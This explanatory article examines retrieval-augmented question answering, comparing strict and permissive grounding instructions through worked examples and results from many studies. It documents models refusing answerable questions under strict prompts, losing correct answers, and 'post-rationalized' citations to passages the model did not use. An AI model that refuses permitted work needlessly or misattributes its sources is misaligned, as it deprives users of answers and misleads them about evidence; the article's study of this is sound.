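# Faithfulness, refusal and lost correct answers in retrieval-augmented question answering

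## How retrieval-augmented question answering works, and the case for strict grounding instructions

Retrieval-augmented question answering combines a language model with a search engine. The search engine finds passages that seem relevant to a question, the system adds them to the model's prompt, and the model then writes an answer. Companies use the method so that a chatbot can answer from manuals, policies or case files that were not in the model's training data, and can stay current after training. Engineers usually call it RAG, for retrieval-augmented generation.

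Developers often instruct the model in the prompt to answer only from the retrieved passages. The model then tends to follow the passages more closely, but it also tends to decline more often, sometimes on questions it would have answered correctly. Whether the instruction is worthwhile depends on how many correct answers the system loses for each wrong answer it avoids, and on how much each matters to the person asking.

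### From question to answer

Suppose a travel company has loaded its guidebooks into a system of this kind, and a customer asks: what is the capital of the state that the Great Ocean Road runs through? (The road is in Victoria, Australia, and the capital of Victoria is Melbourne.)

Microsoft's *Troubleshooting and best practices for Azure OpenAI On Your Data (classic)* describes the steps for one commercial product. Microsoft is now retiring the product, but its design is ordinary enough to serve as an example. Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts the guidebooks into chunks, by default 1,024 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and builds an index of them. The index may include embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

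The system first turns the question into several search queries, using the earlier conversation to resolve anything ambiguous. Here the queries might be "Great Ocean Road location" and "Australian state capitals". It fetches the chunks that match each query, discards those below a similarity threshold, and ranks the rest in one list. The top few chunks go into the prompt with the question, the conversation so far and the developer's instructions. The default is five chunks, according to Microsoft, but the developer can choose three, ten or twenty. The model then writes a response with citations.

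The retrieved passages in the prompt are called the context. Suppose one of the five describes the road's course along the coast of Victoria, but none names Victoria's capital. The guidebooks may well name it in a chunk that scored just under the threshold, ranked sixth, or didn't match the search queries. Microsoft lists as a common complaint that the model responds that information "isn't present in the retrieved documents" even though the source documents contain it, and traces the problem back through these same stages. A refusal therefore means only that the model found no answer in the passages it received.

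### Two sources and three outcomes

The model can also draw on what it learned in training. It almost certainly learned that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria, and it could supply that fact without any passages. Papers call the model's own knowledge "parametric knowledge" because the model stores it in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

When the retrieved text and the model's training agree, as they often do, it hardly matters which one the model uses. Sometimes they conflict. Google's prompting guide for the Gemini 3 models gives the example of a context stating that crabs are fictional and have never existed, which the model may ignore in favor of what it learned in training. Grounding instructions matter most when the context doesn't contain an answer but the model could supply one from training, as with Melbourne. If the model didn't learn the answer in training either,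 it can only decline or guess, and it may not be able to distinguish a guess from something it learned.

Every response is correct, wrong or a refusal. "Melbourne" is correct, "Sydney" is wrong, and "the documents do not name the capital" is a refusal. An answer is correct if it agrees with the true or reference answer, whatever the context says. Faithfulness is the degree to which the context supports the claims in an answer. "Melbourne" is correct but not faithful, because no passage supports it.

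Real responses can be harder to classify. A model might write that the road runs through Victoria but that the passages do not name the capital, which is a refusal that includes useful information. Experimenters need a rule for such cases. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models decline when the passages are defective, and has them print a fixed code when refusing. A second model looks for the code, even with other text around it, and grades every other response from 1 to 5 against reference answers. Scores of 4 and 5 count as correct.

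Reference answers come from published question sets, and three of these recur in the research:

- Natural Questions consists of real queries that people typed into Google, with answers from Wikipedia.
- HotpotQA asks questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article, much as the Great Ocean Road question needs two facts.
- MuSiQue chains two to four simple questions into a single one, and its makers tried to ensure that a model cannot skip a link in the chain.

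Language models train on Wikipedia, so they can answer many of these questions without any passages. This makes it easier to count the correct answers that a strict instruction suppresses. But the counts may not carry over to a company's internal files, because a model can answer few or no questions about those files from its training, so a strict instruction would suppress fewer correct answers.

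### Strict and permissive instructions

A grounding instruction is prompt wording that tells the model to base its answer on the context. A strict one forbids other knowledge and a permissive one allows it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, a guide for developers, offers one of each:

| | Strict | Permissive |
|---|---|---|
| What the model may use | "Only use the documents in the provided External Context" | The context by default, plus "some of your own knowledge" |
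| Condition for answering | The model knows the answer from the context | For own knowledge: the question needs it, and the model is "confident in the answer" |
| If the condition fails | Respond "I don't have the information needed to answer that", even if the user insists | No wording supplied |
| The Great Ocean Road question | Refusal | "Melbourne" |

The strict wording requires the model to judge whether the passages contain enough information for a definite answer (what researchers call "sufficient context"). The permissive wording also requires it to judge how far to trust its own memory, and it can get either judgment wrong.

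Strict grounding instructions are common, and some services include them by default. Microsoft's "Limit responses to your data" setting is on by default; when it is off, the model supplements the documents with its own knowledge. The default prompt in AWS's *Managed RAG with Custom Prompting*, a sample for Amazon's cloud service, requires the model to answer "using only information from the search results" or state that it could not find an exact answer.

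Strict prompts also differ in how much reasoning they allow. Muhamed and colleagues told their models that they "must not use any external knowledge or prior training" but expressly permitted common-sense inference and basic mathematics on the facts in the passages. They also supplied seven refusal codes, so a model could decline because a fact is missing, the passages contradict each other, or the question rests on a false premise. A sample prompt from Google is much stricter. It bars common sense along with the model's own knowledge, adds "Do not assume or infer from the provided facts", and requires the model to report that the information is unavailable unless the context explicitly contains the exact answer.

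Suppose the search had also returned a passage naming Melbourne as the capital of Victoria. Under the RefusalBench prompt, the model could combine the two passages to answer. Google's sample, read literally, would still require a refusal, since no passage states the answer to the question as the customer worded it. Google offers that wording for contexts that differ from the real world, where the model has to set aside its background knowledge. In the same guide, Google warns that a blanket "do not infer" can stop a model from doing simple arithmetic or combining facts from different parts of a document, and recommends asking for deductions from the text while excluding outside information. A strict instruction only needs to forbid outside facts. If it also forbids inference, the model may miss correct answers even when the passages contain everything it needs.

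None of these instructions guarantees that the model will comply. Microsoft describes its own setting as not "a hard switch" and gives advice for cases where the model answers out-of-domain questions anyway. Models also differ in how literally they follow instructions. OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 to follow them more closely than its predecessors, which inferred the developer's intent more freely, so the same strict instruction may well produce more refusals in a newer model than in an older one.

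Advice has also changed. *Using GPT-5.5*, OpenAI's guide for a later model, recommends keeping words like "must" and "only" for rules that should never be broken, such as safety rules. For judgment calls, it recommends giving the model a rule for deciding instead. For answers from documents, it suggests specifying what counts as enough evidence and what the model should do when evidence is missing. It does not settle whether staying within the documents is one of the rules that should never be broken.

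### Refusing for lack of information and refusing for safety

A model may also refuse because a request looks dangerous. Muhamed and colleagues distinguish this "compliance refusal" from refusal for lack of information, which is the only kind a grounding instruction asks for. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) gave two small open models harmless questions with contexts that often included harmful text. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the questions and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%.

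Researchers use the word "over-refusal", meaning refusal of a question the model should have answered, in work on both safety refusals and refusals for lack of evidence, and the two are not always easy to separate in data. Maskey and colleagues used a prompt that was a strict grounding instruction, so where harmful passages had crowded out the useful ones, a model could have declined simply because the answer was not there.

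### The case for strict instructions

Developers' guides recommend strict grounding more than they argue for it. A full argument needs four premises.

1. *An answer supported by the context is more likely to be right.* Somebody chose the documents, while the model's memory may be out of date or partly invented. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for users of its Claude models, relies on this when it suggests that the model look for a supporting quotation for each claim it has made and withdraw any claim that has none. The premise leans on the quality of the collection and of the search: an answer faithful to last year's price list gives last year's price.

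2. *The instruction causes refusals mainly where the model would have been wrong.* This concerns which answers disappear, and not how many. Anthropic writes that explicit permission to say "I don't know" can "drastically reduce false information", without giving figures and without mentioning what happens to true information. The customer who asked about the Great Ocean Road is a case on the other side, since the strict prompt removed a correct answer. The premise allows for such cases as long as they are the minority.

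3. *A model should not answer from its own knowledge when the context gives no support.* Unlike the first two, this is a claim about what the system is for. An insurer may want every statement its chatbot makes to trace back to a policy document, because a customer or a court may ask where it came from. On that view the unsupported "Melbourne" is a fault that happened to do no harm. Some developers build the norm into their definition of quality: Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, spells out "accurate", for a chatbot with a knowledge base, as having documents behind every factual claim and declining when the sources are insufficient.

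4. *A refusal costs enough less than a wrong answer to pay for the correct answers lost.* A refusal sends the customer off to look elsewhere. A wrong answer may send them to the wrong city. The premise needs more than this difference, though, because the refusals that replace correct answers are a pure loss and the savings on the others have to cover it.

The second premise does not follow from the first. If supported answers were right 90% of the time and unsupported ones 70% of the time, the first premise would hold, but a model that refused exactly the unsupported questions would discard seven correct answers for every three wrong ones. The second premise holds only if unsupported answers are wrong more often than right, at least among the questions the instruction makes the model refuse.

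How strong the fourth premise must be depends on the second. Suppose a permissive system gets 70 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and a strict instruction turns 25 of those answers into refusals and leaves the other 75 unchanged. If 15 of the 25 would have been wrong, the strict system ends with 60 right, 15 wrong and 25 refused, so it loses ten correct answers to avoid fifteen errors. Most people would accept that if errors do any real damage. If only 5 of the 25 would have been wrong, the result is 50 right, 25 wrong and 25 refused. The system then loses four correct answers for each error it avoids, so the instruction is worth using only if errors are very harmful.

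Someone who accepts the third premise without exception does not count the lost correct answers as losses, since the system should not give them anyway, and can recommend strict instructions whatever the other numbers are. Anyone who rejects it has to base the case for strict instructions on the other three premises.

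## Faithful answers, correct answers and sufficient context

The first premise in the case for strict instructions is that an answer is more likely to be correct if the context supports it. To test this, an evaluator has to check every answer against the reference answer for correctness and against the passages for faithfulness.

Faithfulness comes in degrees because an answer can make several claims. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) notes that the scoring tool RAGAS measures faithfulness as the share of a response's statements that the context supports. Suppose the travel company's chatbot writes that the Great Ocean Road runs through Victoria and that the capital of Victoria is Melbourne, but the passages support only the first claim. The response scores one half, and the unsupported claim is the one that answers the customer's question.

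### One question, four combinations

The customer wanted the capital of the state that the Great Ocean Road runs through. Four things can happen:

| What the passages contain | Answer | Faithful? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The road runs through Victoria, and Melbourne is Victoria's capital | Melbourne | Yes | Yes |
| The road runs through Victoria, and (a misprint) Geelong is Victoria's capital | Geelong | Yes | No |
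| The road runs through Victoria, with nothing about its capital | Melbourne | No | Yes |
| The road runs through Victoria, with nothing about its capital | Sydney | No | No |

A faithful answer can be wrong even if no passage contains an error. Suppose the search instead returned a guide to Oregon, whose author calls the coast highway "the great ocean road" and mentions Salem, the state capital. The answer "Salem" would be faithful to an accurate passage but wrong, because the passage is about a different road. Experimenters also create faithful wrong answers on purpose. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), for example, replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one.

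Evaluators disagree about what to call a correct answer without support. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) counts it as a hallucination. Other researchers use the term only for wrong answers, so two "hallucination rates" may measure different things.

Strong models give many unsupported answers. In a scientific question-answering task, *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 with systems that check their retrieved passages and decline when the answer is missing. The two models scored higher on the official leaderboard, even though they answered mostly from their own knowledge and their faithfulness scores fell sharply. The leaderboard is an imperfect measure of truth, since some of its metrics reward relevance or word overlap and penalize any refusal.

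### Whether the model used the passage

Suppose a passage does name Melbourne, and the model answers "Melbourne" and cites the passage. The context supports the answer, but the model may have produced the answer from its training and added the citation afterwards.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this "post-rationalization". They count a citation as faithful only if the cited document is in the retrieved set, supports the statement, and causally influenced it. The usual scores test only for support. An evaluator cannot tell from the output whether the model read the answer in the document or remembered it, because the text can be identical in both cases. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) concludes that assessing this kind of faithfulness requires looking inside the model.

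Wallat and colleagues indirectly tested Command R+, a large model that Cohere trained to give grounded answers. They took a short phrase from one of the model's cited statements, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. A model that cites documents for their content should rarely cite one because of a short phrase added at the end. Among the cases where the phrase reappeared in the new answer, Command R+ cited the altered document 12% of the time when it was a random document, and 57% of the time when it was one the model had earlier classified as relevant but had not cited.

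The rate seems to depend heavily on the model, the text and the scoring. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without the pasted words. In one case, the model first cited an article on Heath Ledger for the fact that he played the Joker. After they pasted four words from its answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, it cited the cartoon instead. The model switched citations in this way for 9 to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions and for 3% on a set based on other web text.

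Khan and Bhuyan also note that the model may have been following its instructions, because their prompt told it to use only the passages and the pasted words were in the cartoon passage. They did not check by hand how often this was the case.

A more telling test is to change the facts in the passage and see whether the answer changes too. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, did this as part of a larger benchmark, with a prompt that told models to answer only from the context. For 791 questions they supplied a passage that agreed with the real world and, separately, a version with invented facts. They scored each answer against whatever the passage stated:

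| Model | Gave the passage's answer, true passage | Gave the passage's answer, invented passage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.5% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning | 89.6% | 54.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.4% | 34.5% |

Refusals account for little of the drop. Gemma refused 9% of the questions when given the true passage and 13% when given the invented one, while answers that didn't match the passage rose from about 6% to 45%. The published scores don't separate real-world answers from other mistakes in this group, but the model's own knowledge is the most likely cause of the rise.

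It may not matter to a customer who checks the citation whether the model used the passage, because the passage confirms the answer either way. It matters more to a company whose documents differ from what is generally true, such as an insurer with unusual policy terms. A model can score well on Wikipedia questions by drawing on its training data, so a high score doesn't show that it would follow the insurer's documents.

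### When a context is sufficient

Many researchers have measured whether retrieved passages are relevant to the question, but a relevant passage may not contain the answer the model needs. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question asking which famous laboratory had the room 404 that gave the web's "404" error its name. A passage explaining that a mistyped address can cause the error is highly relevant but doesn't help answer the question.

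Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, proposed a more useful test. A question Q with a context C has sufficient context if and only if there is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C. A plausible answer must be of the right kind, such as a place if the question asks where someone was born, but it doesn't have to be true. For example, the passage that Rashtchian and Juan offer as sufficient for the 404 question places the room at CERN, a story that Robert Cailliau, who worked on the early web there, calls a myth.

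Joren and colleagues apply a stricter standard than the formal definition alone would set. They require the context to allow a *definite* answer, and they count incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory contexts as insufficient. They consider the question "What country does Bob live in?" with a context that states only that Bob lives in Paris. France is a plausible answer, but they call the context insufficient because Bob might live in Paris, Texas. If the context adds that Bob took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, it becomes sufficient, because nobody can take a train from Texas to France.

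Their other hard cases concern inference and ambiguity:

- The context states that Bob's mother was born in New York, and the question is where Bob was born. This is insufficient. It becomes sufficient if the context adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. The model may combine facts, in chains of up to four steps, but may not supply a missing connection.
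- The question is what sport Mia plays, and the context describes a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. This is sufficient, because the context has an answer for whichever Mia the person means. (Someone who doesn't know that there are two would need to hear about both.)

Sufficiency differs from entailment, an older test of whether the context supports a particular answer. A context that entails an answer is sufficient, but a sufficient context need not entail the reference answer. The guidebook with the misprint is sufficient because it gives a definite answer to the customer's question, even though it does not entail "Melbourne". Sufficiency has the practical advantage that a working system can check it without knowing the right answer. For the same reason, the check cannot detect a false document.

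Joren and colleagues automated the check by giving a language model the question, the context and a set of instructions. To test this, people labeled 115 pairs of questions and contexts, many of them deliberately difficult. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, agreed with the labels in 93% of cases. Agreement was 83% for an entailment model that also received the reference answer, and 81% for searching the context for the reference answer. With only 115 pairs, Gemini's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 87% to 96%.

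The label is also all or nothing, but real questions often have several parts. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* observes that a model may need to answer one part and decline another. If the customer asks for the state's capital and its population, and the passages contain only the capital, a single label for both is not much use.

### What the models of 2024 did

The 115 hand-labeled pairs provide a fairly direct test of the first premise. With sufficient context, the share of answers that were correct, excluding refusals, ranged from 74% for Gemma 2 27B to 96% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet across five models. With insufficient context, it was 19 to 29% for four of the models and 60% for GPT-4o. These shares are calculated from the percentages that Joren and colleagues report. The premise holds for all five models, but the figures for insufficient context rest on only 14 to 26 answers per model, and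 the questions with insufficient context may also have been harder.

Joren and colleagues then used the automatic rater to sort a much larger number of questions. Besides MuSiQue and HotpotQA, they used FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, with web pages that people had picked to support the answers. The table gives the share of all questions that each model answered correctly, first with sufficient and then with insufficient context:

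| Model | FreshQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1% / 41.2% | 83.4% / 49.5% | 67.5% / 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 89.1% / 44.1% | 83.4% / 61.4% | 71.9% / 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1% / 33.3% | 74.0% / 40.4% | 66.7% / 38.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5% / 6.9% | 23.3% / 10.1% | 64.1% / 37.9% |

Sufficient context helped every model on every dataset. The researchers were surprised by how often the stronger models were right without it, which they put at 35 to 62% of the time. According to the first version of the paper, the models had been prompted to answer using only the search results.

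The rater found the context insufficient for 55.4% of the MuSiQue questions. For every 100 questions, GPT-4o gave about 37 correct answers with sufficient context and 34 without. Refusing every question with insufficient context would have lost those 34 correct answers and avoided at most 21 wrong ones. On FreshQA, where the context was sufficient for 77.4% of questions, only about 10 of GPT-4o's 79 correct answers per 100 questions came without sufficient context. Joren and colleagues therefore advise against refusing on the rater's label alone, and combine the label with the model's confidence in its answer.

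Joren and colleagues went through examples and found several ways a model can be right when the context is insufficient, but they did not count the cases.

Some correct answers may be lucky guesses. A model that guesses has an even chance of being right on a yes/no question, such as whether there is a total eclipse in the United States this year, and a fair chance of picking which of two bands has more members. If a question is ambiguous, the model may happen to pick the intended meaning.

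In other cases the passages supply part of the answer and the model has to infer or supply the rest. One question asks who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The context states that this is a video game and that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, so the model only has to infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. Another question requires an actress's role in a television show. The context lists the actresses in a film but not their television roles, so the model has to supply that fact from outside the context.

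Sometimes the model knew the answer from training, which Joren and colleagues think explains most of the 35 to 62%. But they report that after they removed the questions each model could answer without any context, the models still got many of the rest right, so partial information in the passages must have helped too.

Mistakes by the rater and by the model that grades the answers partly explain the remaining cases. For example, the rater labeled the context insufficient for a question about cyclists who won three major races in the same year. That context is arguably sufficient, because a reader could find the answer by cross-referencing its lists.

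The mix of questions evidently matters a great deal. On the hand-labeled pairs, which Joren and colleagues chose so that the answers would depend on the context, the five models correctly answered only 8 to 23% of the questions with insufficient context. Questions about a company's internal documents are probably closer to that set than to MuSiQue.

Retrieval also made these models refuse less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 84.1% of questions without context and 52% with it. The refusal rate fell from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Joren and colleagues suspect that any context makes a model more confident. Part of the drop is expected, because a model given the right document no longer needs to refuse. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, where refusing is reasonable without current documents.

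More worryingly, Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without context but 66.1% with insufficient context, according to Rashtchian and Juan. The second percentage covers only questions where the search had failed, so the two are not directly comparable, but this difference seems unlikely to explain a sixfold increase.

### Newer models

By 2026, some models showed the opposite pattern. *DeclineCraft* (2026) includes questions whose answers appear only on pages newer than a cut-off date, so the right response is to decline. Gemini 3 Flash declined 3.7% of these questions without retrieval and 71.3% with it. It still attempted nearly all the answerable questions (97.6% without retrieval and 95.1% with it), and its answer accuracy rose from 54.1% to 76.2%.

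In *MuninAI* (2026), a test of research assistants, retrieval again increased refusals but lowered accuracy. With five retrieved abstracts in the prompt, Qwen3.6's refusal rate rose from 22.6% to 74.9% and its accuracy fell by 21 percentage points, while Qwen3.8's refusal rate rose from 4.0% to 49.8% and its accuracy fell by 18 points. When the search missed the relevant paper, the models refused because the abstracts didn't contain the answer, including on questions they could otherwise have attempted.

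The reversal may be partly due to how often the models refused without documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused everything on FreshQA without documents, so retrieval could only reduce its refusals, whereas Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.8 refused almost nothing, so retrieval could do little except increase theirs. The different questions and prompts presumably contribute too, and nobody seems to have run the old and new models on the same test.

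The benchmark from Zhang and colleagues covers the most models. They paired each question with two nearly identical contexts, one sufficient and one insufficient. For a question about when Massachusetts first required children to attend school, the sufficient passage mentions the beginnings of compulsory education "in Massachusetts in 1852", and the insufficient passage leaves out those four words. They tested 39 open models, counting a model with and without reasoning as two. Of these, 35 answered when the context was insufficient more often than they refused when it was sufficient.

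Gemma 4 31B, one of the better models, answered 23% of the time when the context was insufficient and refused 7% of the time when it was sufficient. Reasoning often made models do worse. Qwen3.6-27B, for example, answered 28% of the insufficient cases without reasoning and 57% with it. Unusually, Olmo 3 7B erred towards refusing, and did so on 48% of the questions for which it had sufficient context. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training may explain why models answer without sufficient context, since reinforcement learning often rewards a correct answer and treats "I don't know" as an error.

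Every model in the benchmark gave some correct answers when the context was insufficient, and within most model families the larger models did so more often. The largest model had about 70 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest commercial models. But if larger models retain more facts from training, correct answers based on those facts will not disappear as models improve.

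### From a faithful answer to a correct one

A developer who adds a strict instruction hopes that the model will stay with the documents and therefore answer correctly. This works only if the context contains the answer, the context is correct, and the model reads it properly.

Whether the context contains the answer depends mainly on the search. In an extreme case where it did not, *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) gave a model true but irrelevant passages and told it to answer only from the context. The model refused in all 147 runs. Without passages, and necessarily with a different instruction, it had answered 83.7% of the same questions correctly. Even with the normal search results, it was about six points less accurate than with no context. When asked which team Kaepernick played for, it replied "San Francisco 49ers" without passages and "Not enough information" with them.

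The model can also misread a context that contains everything it needs. On the hand-labeled pairs with sufficient context, the five models of 2024 answered between 3% and 25% of questions incorrectly. Joren and colleagues traced some such errors to questions that required arithmetic or several facts at once, but they could not explain many others.

More cautious models may refuse instead. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) used puzzles in which a model must work out how two people are related from a list of family ties. GPT-5 with reasoning refused 32.3% of the unambiguous puzzles, although each had sufficient context. It refused 74.0% of the puzzles whose context is labelled sufficient in the data set but would leave room for doubt in real families. Refusals in the second group are harder to call failures, because a careful person might also hesitate.

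An evaluator with only the question, the passages and the answer can spot an unsupported claim or a missing fact, but can't tell from these alone whether the passages are correct. If a passage misprints the capital of Victoria as Geelong, the evaluator would give the answer "Geelong" full marks for faithfulness. Joren and colleagues found cases like this in published question sets, where the source and the reference answer disagreed and a model that followed the source was marked wrong. A strict instruction to use only the passages cannot help here and may do harm, because the model has probably learned that the capital is Melbourne, and following the instruction means ignoring the one piece of knowledge that could have exposed the misprint.

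## What strict instructions do to refusals and correct answers

The second premise is that most of the answers a strict instruction turns into refusals would have been wrong. An experimenter can test this by giving a model the same questions and passages twice, changing only the instruction, and comparing the responses.

Few comparisons isolate the effect of a single rule, because a typical strict instruction combines a ban on outside knowledge with a refusal rule and often an answer format. Researchers have varied different parts of the instruction, and the results depend on which part they changed.

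### Emphasizing "I don't know"

Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues (2025), in an appendix to *PRISMRAG*, compared four prompts for Llama 3.3 70B. The paper comes from Meta and is mainly about training. The test questions were the researchers' own, mostly about things that change, such as news and sports results, and the context consisted of web pages. All four prompts told the model to ground its response in the pages and let it apologize instead of answering if the pages didn't help. The prompts differed only in the reasoning steps that followed:

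| Prompt | Reasoning steps | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Work out what is needed, go through the pages, answer | 69.9% | 18.4% | 11.7% |
| B | Evaluate each page, then answer, with emphasis on saying "I don't know" if the information is insufficient | 63.2% | 15.5% | 21.4% |
| C | The same as B without the emphasis | 69.2% | 18.7% | 12.1% |
| D | Think before answering | 69.3% | 19.6% | 11.1% |

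(The last column also includes responses that didn't fully address the question.)

The small differences among A, C and D could easily be due to chance, but the difference between B and C is much larger. The emphasis nearly doubled refusals, even though the model was already allowed to decline. Correct answers fell by 6.0 points and wrong answers by 3.2, so the system lost almost two correct answers for each error it avoided. Selective accuracy, the share of the model's answers that were correct, rose only from 78.7% to 80.3%.

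Taken at face value, these figures mean that about 35% of the lost answers were wrong, compared with 21% of all the answers under prompt C. The model did better than random refusal, which would have lost 3.7 correct answers for every error it removed. But most of the answers the model withheld would have been correct, whereas the premise requires most of them to be wrong.

These are net changes, so they can hide movement in both directions. For 1,000 questions, the simplest reading is that 60 correct answers and 32 wrong ones became refusals. The totals would be the same if 90 correct answers and 2 wrong ones became refusals while 30 wrong answers became correct, perhaps because the model read the pages more carefully. They would also be the same if 30 correct answers and 62 wrong ones became refusals while another 30 correct answers became wrong. The premise would fail badly in one of these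 cases and hold comfortably in another.

### Following each answer

Yohanes Andre Setiawan avoided this problem in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* by recording what happened to each answer. The experiment used three small models: Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each received 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA, always with five passages, in up to four versions:

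- *Supportive*: the passages that contain the answer, repeated to fill all five places.
- *Degraded*: the same passages in three places, and related passages without the answer in the other two.
- *Missing*: five related passages without the answer.
- *Misleading*: one passage in which a plausible wrong answer replaces the correct one, and four passages without the answer.

The baseline prompt already told the model to answer "using ONLY the provided context". A second prompt added one rule, to abstain if the context did not contain enough information. Both prompts banned outside knowledge, so comparing them shows the effect of the refusal rule alone. Both also made the model fill in a field with "answer" or "abstain", so it could decline even without the rule.

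With supportive passages, the rule cut the share of questions answered from 91.7% to 79.3%. It turned 378 answers into refusals, while the published rates imply that only about five refusals became answers. Of the 378 lost answers, 205 (54.2%) had been wrong and 173 (45.8%) correct, which narrowly supports the premise.

The count also tends to overstate how many errors the rule avoided, because it treats an answer as wrong unless it matches the reference answer exactly, apart from details such as capitals and punctuation. Only 71 of the 205 wrong answers had no words in common with the reference. One of these named Tom Kane as the actor who plays Yoda in *Revenge of the Sith*, where the reference is Frank Oz. Setiawan describes the other 134 as near-misses. If a human grader accepted all of them, 81% of the lost answers would have been correct, and the rule would have lost more than four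 correct answers for each error it avoided. The true share is probably between the exact-match figure and 81%, since an answer can share a word with the reference and still be wrong.

By the same strict standard, 43% of all baseline answers to questions with supportive passages were wrong, so the answers that became refusals were wrong only somewhat more often than average. If the remaining answers stayed the same, selective accuracy rose from 56.9% to about 58.7%. This is close to the 1.6-point gain in the Meta experiment, which used a much larger model and different questions.

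The effect varies widely between models, and Phi-4-mini accounts for about three quarters of the net loss of answers. On Natural Questions, adding the rule to the prompt cut Phi-4-mini's answer rate from 89.0% to 56.2%, but Qwen2.5's only from 92.0% to 90.8%.

The refusal rule led models to lose more correct answers when two irrelevant passages were added to the context. Setiawan looked at questions that each model had answered correctly with supportive passages under the rule. With the degraded context, the models refused 2.2% of these questions under the baseline prompt and 8.7% under the rule. Setiawan manually checked 200 degraded contexts and judged only 4% insufficient to answer the question. A third prompt, which had the models reason step by step about whether the context was sufficient before deciding, raised refusals on the same questions to 11.5%.

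### When the passages don't contain the answer

The refusal rule is meant for contexts that lack the answer, and in those cases the models followed it, answering at most 1% of the questions. Llama and Qwen answered fewer than 4% even with the baseline prompt, so the rule changed little for them. It made a large difference only for Phi-4-mini on Natural Questions, where the answer rate fell from 26.7% to 1.0%.

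Few of these refusals can have replaced a correct answer, because without any passages the three models together got only 12% of the tested questions right. The best result for any model on either question set was 33%. When models know this little, refusing after a failed search mostly prevents errors, as the premise requires.

Larger models can lose more correct answers under strict instructions. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 125 questions about facts in Wikidata, a public database. The models received short factual statements from the database as context instead of passages. Canedo scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match).

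With no facts in the context, the models scored 0.035 under a strict prompt, compared with 0.299 when the prompt told them to answer to the best of their knowledge. Canedo points out that empty contexts occur mostly in experiments. The result was similar, though, when the context held facts about a different question, which is closer to a failed search. The models scored 0.005 under the strict prompt and 0.231 under a permissive one. A reworded strict prompt had much the same effect as the original.

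The strict prompt therefore suppressed nearly everything these models could have answered from memory. That doesn't refute the premise, because a score of 0.299 is low. Many of the answers from memory must have been wrong or incomplete, and the strict prompt prevented those too, though Canedo doesn't count them. *In RAG We Trust?* is a clearer counterexample, because without retrieval its model had correctly answered most of the questions that it refused when given irrelevant passages.

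Permission to use outside knowledge also worked better for some models than for others. With unrelated facts and the permissive prompt, GPT-5 scored 0.387 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.027. The permissive prompt helped only on questions the models could already answer unaided, where they scored 0.551, compared with 0.006 on the rest. Nearly all questions about a company's internal documents would be ones the models couldn't answer unaided.

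### Strict, permissive or no passages at all

A developer who is choosing between a strict and a permissive prompt would like to know how they compare with ordinary search results, where some contexts are good and others are not. Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, made this comparison with 3,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,500 medical questions. Their strict prompt allowed only the retrieved evidence and required the response "NO_ANSWER" if the evidence did not clearly support an answer. Their permissive prompt allowed the evidence and general knowledge. In a third condition, the models had no passages. The table gives F1 scores for the harder questions:

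| Model and questions | Strict | Permissive | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, hard HotpotQA | 0.473 | 0.579 | 0.515 |
| GPT-4o mini, hard HotpotQA | 0.411 | 0.609 | 0.427 |
| Llama 3 8B, hard HotpotQA | 0.149 | 0.296 | 0.195 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, medical reasoning | 0.176 | 0.357 | 0.340 |
| GPT-4o mini, medical reasoning | 0.089 | 0.161 | 0.127 |
| Llama 3 8B, medical reasoning | 0.226 | 0.306 | 0.306 |

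Elchafei and colleagues also tested easier questions, which makes 15 combinations of model and question type. In all 15, the model scored higher with the permissive prompt than with the strict one. In 13, it scored lower with the strict prompt than with no passages, although two of those gaps are negligible.

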